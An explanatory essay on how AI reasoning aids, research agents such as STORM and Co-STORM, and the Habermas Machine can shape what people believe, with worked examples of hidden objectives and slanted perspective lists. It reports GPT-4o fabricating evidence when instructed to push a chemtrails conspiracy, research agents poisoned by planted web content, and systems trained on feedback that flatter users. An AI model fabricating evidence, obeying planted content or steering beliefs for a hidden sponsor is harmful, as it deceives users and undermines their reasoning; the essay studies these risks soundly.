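# How AI systems that help people reason can be used to steer what they believe

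## The parts of a system that guides what people believe

Some AI systems help people reason about a subject by gathering what is known about it, representing the viewpoints people hold, and predicting how a reader will respond to an explanation. General chatbots do much of this whenever someone asks them about a vaccine or a tax proposal. Such a system can help its users reach well-founded beliefs or move them toward beliefs that someone else has chosen. Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by concealment or by bypassing a person's reasoning, although researchers disagree about where it begins. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, and consider much of its influence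 harmless or even beneficial.

What a chatbot tells someone about a disputed claim depends on the goal its makers give it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence in the claim was 49 out of 100. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to argue for the claim. It fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99. In a second conversation with the same participant, GPT-4o was instructed to argue against the claim. It rebutted the false statements, explaining for instance that the trails are ordinary contrails, and confidence fell to 10. The researchers had by then also told the participant that the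 first conversation was misleading, so the arguments alone may not account for the whole drop. This case is extreme, and the average participant's confidence changed much less.

### Five working parts

A system that guides what people believe has five parts. The *subject model* is its representation of a topic: the sources, the claims in them and the viewpoints people take. The *audience model* predicts how particular people will respond to a given message. The *text generator* writes the messages. The *objective* is what someone has instructed or trained the system to bring about, and the *success measure* scores its output during training or use. A *reasoning aid* is a system whose objective is to help users reach the beliefs that the evidence supports.

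In a chatbot, a single neural network performs several of these functions at once, so nobody can take out the audience model and read it like a customer database. The objective and the success measure are also easy to confuse. A company may want its chatbot to inform customers but score it by how many of them click "helpful". If the company then trains the chatbot on those clicks, it will get more clicks, which are only partial evidence that anyone learned something.

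### How a chatbot supplies them

The text generator is a language model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception, describes such models as trained to predict patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Text on that scale contains facts and errors about most subjects, along with many arguments and the replies to them. The model therefore starts with material for both a subject model and an audience model.

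Retrieval adds to the subject model when the system is used. The system searches the web or a private collection of documents and places what it finds in the model's input, so the answer can draw on newer or more specialised sources than the training text. Whoever chooses the collection partly shapes the answer in advance.

Post-training follows the first stage of training and shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train the model further on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on people's ratings. People cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict an output's score. The reward model can then replace the raters during training. A system can also use it when responding to a user, by having the language model write several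 drafts and sending the one with the highest predicted score.

The last part is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the *operator* writes and users normally do not see. An operator is a company or person who builds a product on a developer's model. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, the operator's second and the user's third. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the hidden messages and that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals", where "developer" means the operator. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults under these rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an explicit instruction can override them, within limits that neither operators nor users can lift. OpenAI continues to revise the rules. Its *Model Release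 Notes* (2026) list an August 18 update that clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

Control over the five parts is therefore divided, roughly as follows.

| Part | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Chooses the training text | Chooses the documents to search | Words the question, adds files |
| Audience model | Trains on conversations and ratings | May supply customer profiles | Reveals views and circumstances |
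| Text generator | Trains the language model | Picks a model to build on | Sometimes picks from a menu |
| Objective | Sets it in post-training | Sets it in the system prompt | Makes a request |
| Success measure | Collects ratings, trains a reward model | May track sales or return visits | May rate an answer |

Users supply a lot of the material, but they have much less control over the last two rows and may not know what the other parties have put there.

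### Choosing a message by its score

A simple scheme shows how the parts fit together. The text generator drafts some candidate messages. For each message *m*, the audience model predicts *b′*, the belief that the user will hold after reading it. The success measure gives that belief a score, *S(b′)*, and the system sends the message with the highest expected score:

*m\** = the message *m* for which the sum of *p(b′ | m) × S(b′)*, taken over all possible beliefs *b′*, is largest.

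Here *p(b′ | m)* is the predicted probability that message *m* leaves the user with belief *b′*.

Suppose a user's belief in a claim is 55 out of 100, the evidence supports 30, and a sponsor wants it to be 80. The system can choose from three messages, and for simplicity we assume it predicts their effects with certainty. The first message leads to a belief of 35, the second to 55, and the third to 72. Each message's score is the negative of the distance between the resulting belief and a target, so a perfect score is zero. The target is 30 for accuracy, 55 for leaving the user's belief unchanged, and 80 for the sponsor.

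| Message | Predicted belief | Accuracy score | Undisturbed score | Sponsor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | **−5** | −20 | −45 |
| Second | 55 | −25 | **0** | −25 |
| Third | 72 | −42 | −17 | **−8** |

Each score selects a different message. The user, the evidence, the drafts and the predictions are the same in all three columns.

Using the expected score matters when predictions are uncertain, because the average belief can be close to the evidence even when many readers' beliefs are far from it. Suppose a fourth message moves half of its readers to 10 and the other half to 60. Their average belief is 35, just as with the first message. But the readers at 10 are 20 points from the evidence and those at 60 are 30 points from it, so the expected accuracy score is −25, no better than leaving everyone at 55.

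Combining two objectives can also make the result very sensitive to how they are weighted. If the system adds the accuracy score and the sponsor's score with equal weight, all three messages tie at −50, because any belief between 30 and 80 has the same total distance to the two targets. With slightly more weight on accuracy, the system chooses the first message, and with slightly more on the sponsor's score, it chooses the third, so a tiny change in a setting the user never sees moves the resulting belief from 35 to 72. Scoring by squared distance would remove this jump and favour the second message at equal weights. The formula used to measure success is therefore a design choice too, even though it looks like a technicality.

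Few chatbots carry out this calculation explicitly. A system that ranks several drafts with a reward model comes closest. Post-training builds the preference into the network in advance, making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. With a system prompt, the model writes text that fits the instruction without using a score. The scheme idealises all three methods and is useful for identifying which quantity to ask about.

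### Who says what the evidence supports

The three scores require their owners to know different amounts. The sponsor only has to choose a number. A score for leaving users undisturbed requires their starting belief, which they can report. The accuracy score requires someone to judge that the evidence supports the figure of 30.

Developers can often check a model's answers in mathematics and computer code automatically and reward it for being right. They can seldom do this for disputed claims about politics or health. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve how a society forms its beliefs, says it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Training a model for truth requires developers to define truth, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and it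 can backfire by rewarding deceptions that are harder to detect.

In the worked example, if the person who sets the accuracy target wrongly believes that the evidence supports 70, the third message scores highest, and a system aiming for accuracy does exactly what the sponsor wanted. Two of Forethought's suggestions would partly address this. One is to test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. The other is to train models on forecasts, which can be checked against later events. Both require questions whose answers someone can establish, which rules out many of the beliefs people care about most.

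### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if people can use it both to do good and to cause harm. The standard examples come from biology and chemistry, where the research behind a medicine may also help someone build a weapon. Costello and colleagues call the capacity to persuade "fundamentally dual-use", and the worked example shows why, since an honest teacher would need the same three predictions as the sponsor. Both benefit if the audience model gets better at predicting which objection holds a reader back. A richer subject model also helps both, since the sponsor can search it for true facts that favour one side.

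The two uses are not necessarily equally powerful, since true claims may have better evidence behind them and readers may notice. Forethought calls the comparison between how well an AI system persuades people of true things and how well it persuades them of anything at all "asymmetric persuasion". Costello and colleagues tested the size of this gap by reversing a chatbot's instruction. Dual use also complicates regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation will probably curtail educational and other beneficial uses.

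### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on persuasion often report their results in percentage points, which are steps on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale may measure how strongly a person says they believe something, or the share of people who agree with a statement or do something. An average shift of 10 points on a belief scale may mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a few people moved a long way and the rest hardly at all. A change in points also differs from a change in per cent. When Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories, average belief fell by 12.1 points from a starting level of 55, which is a fall of 22 per cent.

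The other unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 84 per cent of it.

Measuring the effect in standard deviations can mislead, because the result depends on how much participants' answers vary. The same fall of 12.1 points amounts to 1.06 standard deviations, which sounds enormous but implies a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The answers were that close together because the researchers had asked each participant for a claim they were uncertain about. In a group with a standard deviation of 30 points, an identical fall would be 0.4 standard deviations.

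### Early warnings

People worried about such systems before capable chatbots existed. In *Persuasion Tools*, a November 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2020) quoted a prediction by the computer engineer Wei Dai that users would one day enter any conclusion and a target audience, and the system would return the most convincing arguments. Such a system has an objective and a model of its audience, but no accuracy score. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation and expected gradual progress, with defences improving as well. He thought societies would probably get worse at forming beliefs, though not massively.

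In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) examined the success measure more closely. She treated the difference between training a system to persuade and training it to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A training signal for persuasion is cheap to collect. A developer can compare two versions of an advertisement, or pay people to chat with a system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations. Developers can also train a system to persuade without intending to. Barnes argued that training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing misconceptions.

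In one of her scenarios, users come to trust an assistant on questions where they cannot check its answers, because it is reliable on everyday matters where they can. She gave a 30 per cent probability that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and 15 per cent for a much stronger system that about half of people would trust above their other sources after talking to it. She called the figures "very made-up".

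Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and political canvassing in the United States seemed to have very small effects. What people say straight after a conversation is an easy signal to collect, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what they believe or what they will act on a month later. She thought follow-up surveys and records of how people use a product over time could provide a better signal.

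## How AI maps a subject and the viewpoints on it

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources in several rounds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one. A chatbot's subject model is mostly hidden inside a neural network, but a research agent writes much of its own down as it works, as questions, lists of sources and an outline. Researchers can therefore examine the choices that shape a reader's conclusion, many of which the agent makes before it starts writing the report.

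### STORM

An early and well-documented example is STORM, a system from Stanford University that researches a topic and writes an article in the style of Wikipedia. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, started from the observation that language models mostly ask basic questions about a topic, such as what happened and when. They expected that questions from several perspectives would turn up more, and that good follow-up questions would depend on the answers to earlier ones. STORM works in five steps:

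1. Perspectives. The language model lists related topics, and the program collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these the model derives *N* perspectives, each in the form of a Wikipedia editor with a particular role or concern. The program adds a "basic fact writer" to cover the general ground.
2. Questions. For each perspective, the model plays a writer who interviews an expert, one question at a time, for up to *M* rounds.
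3. Sources. The model turns each question into search queries. A filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources discards some of the results, and the model, now playing the expert, answers from the rest.
4. Outline. The model drafts an outline from the topic alone and then revises it using the conversations.
5. Writing. For each section, the program picks the collected sources closest in meaning to the section's headings. The model writes the section from them, with citations.

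In the experiments, *N* and *M* were both 5. With the basic fact writer, that makes six conversations and at most 30 questions.

The perspectives come from the headings of existing articles on similar topics, so a concern those articles rarely cover is less likely to get its own editor. In Shao and colleagues' example, the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner might ask about transport and the budget, while a layperson might ask for general information. A human rights lawyer would ask other questions, but they are included only if the model lists that perspective.

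STORM gives every perspective the same number of rounds, but one side of a dispute can still get more attention than another. If four perspectives concern a policy's benefits and one concerns its drawbacks, the benefits can get 20 questions and the drawbacks only 5. The source filter doesn't correct for this, since a collection of reliable sources can still lean one way. The outline can also exclude material that the search found, because a source that matches none of the headings may never reach the model when it writes.

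Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 topics from recent, high-quality Wikipedia articles. To find out what the list of perspectives contributed, they also ran STORM without it, keeping the total number of questions the same. The average number of different sources fell from about 100 to 54, but the outlines hardly changed. With the model GPT-3.5, the outlines covered 86.3 per cent of the headings in the human-written articles with perspectives and 84.5 per cent without, counting headings with similar meanings as partial matches. Someone who compared only the outlines would therefore probably miss the drop in sources.

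Ten experienced Wikipedia editors then compared STORM's articles with those of a simpler system that also searched the web and worked from an outline. Two editors judged each of 20 pairs, and they preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 judgements. They rated its organisation at 4.00 out of 7, against 3.25 for the simpler system. They also rated its coverage higher, at 4.00 against 3.58, but in such a small sample that difference could be due to chance. All ten editors agreed that STORM could help them prepare an article. But seven said its articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", even though STORM had asked questions from six perspectives. The researchers attributed the tone mainly to the web sources.

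### Co-STORM

STORM's readers see only the finished article and cannot redirect the research. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents Co-STORM, which turns the research into a conversation that the user can read and join at any time. The language model plays several experts. When the topic was AlphaFold 3, an AI system used in biology, it chose an AI expert, a geneticist and a molecular biologist. The experts take turns asking and answering questions, and the program sorts what they find into a tree of topics, which later serves as the outline of a report.

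Left to themselves, the experts tended to add more and more detail to the same point. Co-STORM therefore has a moderator, also played by the model, who comes in with a new question after two consecutive turns of answers. The moderator draws on material that the system has retrieved but that nobody has cited since the moderator last spoke. The program ranks each piece of this material by the score

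*T* ᵅ × (1 − *Q*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where *T* is its similarity in meaning to the topic, *Q* is its similarity to the question that led the system to find it, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Material scores well if it is relevant to the topic but doesn't directly answer the question. The aim is to show users things they would not have known to ask about.

Suppose the topic is a town's decision to close a street to cars, and the question is whether the air became cleaner. A passage about pollution has *T* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.8, and a passage about wheelchair users has *T* = 0.6 and *Q* = 0.2. With α at 0.5, the value Jiang and colleagues used, the pollution passage scores 0.40 and the wheelchair passage 0.69, so the moderator is more likely to ask about wheelchair users. With α at 0.9, the pollution passage ranks first, with 0.70 to 0.62. The user doesn't see α or the ranking. Because the rule measures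 only how closely texts are related, it can promote a trivial fact as easily as an important one.

Jiang and colleagues first tested Co-STORM on 100 requests from users of STORM's public website, with one language model simulating the user and another grading the reports. Co-STORM scored 3.05 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.50 for STORM with follow-up questions and 2.44 for a chatbot with web search. Removing the moderator, which looks for unused material, lowered the depth score from 3.77 to 3.41, while reducing the three experts to one left it at 3.77.

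The researchers then recruited 20 volunteers and excluded one whose session left no record. Seven of the ten who compared Co-STORM with Google Search preferred Co-STORM, as did seven of the nine who compared it with the chatbot. Participants found that it took less effort and was better at avoiding echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. They also rated it higher for unexpected discoveries, at 3.90 out of 5 against 2.70 for Google Search. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small, and the study measured people's impressions of the tool, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. Some users wanted to manage the experts' perspectives themselves instead of leaving that choice to the model.

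### One question, two lists of perspectives

The list of perspectives can change a report's message even if every sentence is accurate. In an invented example, a town closes Mill Street to cars for a year, and someone asks a research agent how well the closure worked. The published evidence consists of seven findings, all correct. The agent runs twice, first with an air-quality scientist, a road-safety engineer and a pedestrian campaigner as its perspectives, and then with a shopkeeper, a resident of a neighbouring street and a disability advocate. Both runs also include a basic fact writer.

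| Finding | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| The closure began in March and lasted a year | Yes | Yes |
| Air pollution on the street fell by 30 per cent | Yes | No |
| Traffic injuries there fell from 12 to 4 | Yes | No |
| The number of pedestrians rose by 25 per cent | Yes | No |
| Sales in the street's shops fell by 8 per cent | No | Yes |
| Traffic on neighbouring streets rose by 15 per cent | No | Yes |
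| Disabled residents had longer trips to the pharmacy | No | Yes |

Readers of the first report will probably conclude that the closure was a success, and readers of the second that it was a mistake. Checking the sentences against their sources would find no errors in either report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that factuality checks "cannot penalize omitted knowledge". Counting the missing findings wouldn't distinguish the reports either, since each contains four of the seven. An evaluator would have to check which side the missing findings favour. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) calls for benchmarks that measure diversity of perspectives and the presence of opposing viewpoints, as well as coverage of the evidence.

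The agent could collect all seven findings if it ran with all six perspectives, but the outline might still leave some out. If its headings are "Air quality", "Safety" and "Street life", the figures on shop sales don't clearly fit under any of them.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The model might produce the first list because Wikipedia's articles on pedestrian zones have headings about pollution and safety. But an operator who wanted readers to support the closure could choose that list on purpose, without telling the system to persuade anyone. Misleading people with true statements in this way is a form of paltering.

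An experiment found that an AI summary's emphasis can shift readers' attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary stressed, and the benefits and harms groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The effect on support for policies was weaker, and only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed it. No group saw a balanced summary, so the experiment can't show how much one would have helped.

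A writer can also slant a text through choice of words, without leaving out any facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares news summaries by language models with those by people, and finds that several of the models more often use wording that guides how readers interpret an event.

### The user's wording and the agent's search

Users also influence the selection, sometimes without noticing. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to public AI search tools, including five deep research agents. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position implied by the question. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 agent to 94.8 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. Their questions included "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace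 fossil fuels?", which asks for the reasons on one side, so a one-sided answer does what the user requested. The GPT-5 agent also gave one-sided answers when the researchers worded the same debate in opposite ways. Two people who started with opposite suspicions could each receive a long, cited report that supported their own.

The citations were not always a reliable check. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that between 50 and 79 per cent of the agents' citations supported the sentences they were attached to. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model rated the citations, and its ratings matched those of human annotators only moderately well.

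The first things an agent finds can also influence what it looks for next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that keep the question and documents fixed while changing the order of the search results, the agent's earlier work or a hypothesis supplied by the user. In one example, an agent given a wrong hypothesis answered differently from an agent given none, although both had opened evidence against the hypothesis. The tests also suggest that earlier work on a dead end can lead an agent to keep pursuing it.

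An agent normally opens only some of the documents its searches return, and these may not represent the rest. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) introduces a statistical method for estimating what the whole set of candidate documents supports. On a public research agent, the method's error was 60.1 per cent lower than the error from averaging over the documents the agent had opened.

Outsiders can influence a report too, by planting content online for agents to find. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) demonstrated this on open agents, including STORM and Co-STORM. None of the defences they tried solved the problem without making the reports worse. They didn't run the full test on commercial agents, because that would have required putting false content on the live web.

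### Research agents since 2025

The basic sequence has changed little since STORM. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Newer systems use stronger models and often split the work among several agents. According to *CompareDR* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Research runs agents in parallel, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train Kimi-Researcher to reason and use tools. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward an agent when its open-ended reports meet a list of criteria, so whoever writes the list influences which facts and viewpoints the agent learns to look for.

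In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) warns that early findings can steer later searches and narrow the perspectives an agent explores. In their system, three planners search separately and each propose a plan. Another agent merges the proposals, a critic looks for gaps and a reviser fills them. Researchers then write the sections in parallel, and editors remove overlaps. On a set of development tasks, merging three plans raised coverage of the required content from 53.8 per cent to 60.5 per cent, and the finished reports also improved. Further rounds of criticism had mixed effects. The plan does not change once research on the sections begins, even during editing, so a viewpoint missing from it will reach the report only if a researcher happens to find it.

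STORM's successor, *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), goes further in directing its research. It uses Co-STORM for a first look at a topic, then explores databases as well as the web. After some exploration it forms a thesis, which it uses to choose its next questions and revises as evidence comes in. The thesis gives the report a coherent argument, but it may also steer the search away from evidence for a different one. The system checks each drafted section against the cited sources, but that would not reveal any evidence the search missed.

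Several groups have measured how much these agents leave out. The scores in the table are not comparable, because each group used different tasks and criteria.

| Test | What the report had to do | Best system tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-Bench, 2025 | Review earlier research for 63 scientific papers | OpenAI Deep Research | 31% |
| DeepResearch Bench II, 2026 run | Meet criteria drawn from experts' articles, 132 tasks | LongCat-DeepResearch | 51% |
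| DRBench Pro, 2026 | Cover linked facts from Wikipedia, 144 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 57% |
| LifeSearch, 2026 | Meet experts' criteria on 203 everyday and work tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% |

In the oldest of these tests, *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave STORM a newer language model, and it scored only 7 per cent. When they gave their own system the important sources directly, its coverage of essential facts rose from 31 to 53 per cent. Better searching would therefore help a lot, but the system still left out nearly half of the essential facts when it had the right sources.

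The DRBench Pro result calls for some caution. Huang and colleagues built their reference material from Wikipedia, so an agent gets no credit for a viewpoint that Wikipedia omits. They also used Claude Opus 4.8 to select the material and write the criteria, which may have given its successor an advantage. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relied on people for this work, and they spent more than 4,500 hours on the criteria. It found that agents sometimes left out things the user had specifically asked for or used evidence from outside the requested period.

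### What readers gain

An incomplete report may still be better than what its reader would otherwise have read. Few people would read a hundred sources about a street closure before forming an opinion, and many would read one article, perhaps from an outlet they already agree with. Even a report that covers half the relevant facts could widen their view.

AI summaries can also remove some of the slant in their sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports an audit of 41,331 summaries that three AI-powered browsers made of articles from 15 news outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were substantially less partisan than the articles and expressed less anger and fear. This is consistent with the finding that language models frame events more often than people do, because that finding came from a comparison with human-written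 summaries rather than the original articles. However, about 17 per cent of the sentences in the audited summaries lacked support in the source articles, which is a lot if readers don't check.

Showing people more viewpoints doesn't guarantee that they take them in. In *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a dialogue system presented participants with alternative views and asked them questions about each one. Changing how the system represented people's positions changed which viewpoints participants encountered, but not how accurately they could reconstruct those viewpoints afterwards. Participants were about as accurate on points where they opposed a viewpoint as on points where they agreed with it, but markedly less accurate on points where either they or the viewpoint had no position.

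## How AI predicts what people will accept

An audience model predicts how a particular person will respond to a message, which a system can't determine from a list of viewpoints on the subject alone. Most chatbots don't have a separate audience model, but a few systems do, and researchers can train it, test it and remove it to see what changes.

### The Habermas Machine

One such system, the Habermas Machine, writes statements that people who disagree can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind to help small groups discuss political questions, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16, and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The machine works as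 a "caucus mediator", meaning it deals with each person in private and then makes a proposal to the whole group.

A discussion of one question usually has five participants and takes about 15 minutes. Each participant first has five minutes to write down an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model, the generator, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements. For each participant, a smaller model then reads that person's opinion and predicts how they would rank the 16 drafts. This smaller model, which Tessler and colleagues call the personalized reward model, is the system's audience model. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning draft.

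The program runs this procedure several times to give the participants a choice of statements. They rate and rank the statements, and their real rankings decide which one goes forward. Each participant then writes a private critique of it. The generator drafts new statements from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, the program simulates the elections again, and the participants vote on the results. Finally, they choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

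The reward model learned to predict rankings from earlier sessions, in which people had ranked statements after writing their own opinions. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, such as "this person preferred statement A to statement B", and trained the model to give each statement a score that fits those choices. If *A* and *B* are the two scores, the predicted probability that the person prefers statement A is

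*e*ᴬ / (*e*ᴬ + *e*ᴮ).

If statement A scores 2 and statement B scores 1, for example, the participant should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The scores depend on the participant's opinion as well as on the statement, so the same statement can score well for one participant and badly for another. The model's only information about a participant is what that person has written on the question, and the average opinion is 65 words long.

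### How people responded to it

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each group at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over the human mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

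The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. But when the researchers controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A separate group of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not reliably better or worse at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

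Participants preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques to the first winner between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. That might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine ignored the critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when they took account of the critiques.

The audience model also affected how strongly people endorsed the statements. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. The trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions for the task but no special training.

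Participants' own views moved during the sessions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if one person had crossed to the larger side in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, participants said their view was unchanged in 60 per cent of cases, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

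Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their agreement did not change. Reading what others think was therefore not enough to bring people together. The effect may come from mediation in general, since views converged by a similar amount in the discussions where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

A system could please a group by flattering the majority. To check for this, the researchers placed each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

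The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that views shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The shifts were a side effect, since nobody had set the machine up to change people's views on prisons or asylum, and its success was measured by whether people endorsed the statements.

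The new beliefs were not necessarily better founded, because the assembly had no expert testimony and the machine cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may produce ill-informed statements from ill-informed opinions. They recommend using it only as part of a larger process that includes selecting participants carefully.

### Objections

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy of technology, doubts that agreement is the right thing to maximise. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that democratic deliberation has to explore conflicting values as well as find common ground. A statement everyone endorses may be a compromise in wording that leaves the conflict unresolved. He points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect the people they disagreed with.

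Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement", which gives them shared information for later decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it fits less well with the finding that people's positions on the questions themselves converged.

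People may also trust the machine because they think it is objective. Sætra fears that they may then examine its statements less critically and forget that its designers made political choices. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, and they call for research on how such perceptions affect the outcome.

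In the original paper's experiments, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The researchers also tested whether groups shifted more when the statements they saw leaned further to one side, and found no reliable relationship. This is some evidence that slanted statements did not cause the shifts, but it doesn't show that participants would have noticed a deliberate slant.

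Sætra's last main objection is that participants never talk to one another. He argues that disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, and that a process without them hardly deserves to be called deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships, but say it is quick and cheap and avoids some of the social pressure and unequal speaking time of a live meeting. Their experiments can't settle which matters more, because they didn't compare the machine with live group discussion. The participants who saw each other's opinions without mediation only read and rated them.

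In larger groups, the method may under-represent minority views. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five and suggest that the method could extend to hundreds of people, since newer language models can read a thousand opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising large sets of opinions and found that they consistently under-represented minority views. Those models wrote their summaries directly, without a simulated election, so the Habermas Machine might do better, but the balance it achieved in groups of five might not hold in groups of hundreds.

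### Three winners from the same predictions

Someone has to decide how to use a system's predictions of what people will accept. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl disagree about whether Mill Street should stay closed to cars. A system funded by a company that builds car parks drafts three statements for them. The first has no value to the company, the second mentions parking in passing, and the third recommends a new car park. The table shows how strongly the system predicts each person will endorse each statement, from 0 to 100.

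| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Lowest | Total | Value to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 70 | 65 | 60 | **60** | 195 | 0 |
| Statement 2 | 95 | 90 | 20 | 20 | **205** | 2 |
| Statement 3 | 62 | 58 | 52 | 52 | 172 | **10** |

A rule that maximises the lowest endorsement picks statement 1. A rule that maximises total endorsement picks statement 2, although Carl strongly dislikes it. A rule that maximises value to the sponsor while keeping everyone's endorsement at 50 or above picks statement 3.

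Ana, Ben and Carl all endorse statement 3. A survey after the session would find unanimous support and would not reveal the sponsor. Each of them would have rated statement 1 seven or eight points higher, but they can't say so if they never see it.

The Habermas Machine uses ranked voting rather than adding up scores. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. Ana and Ben rank statement 2 first and Carl ranks it last, so it beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins. When the comparisons form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method gives more weight to the larger majorities.

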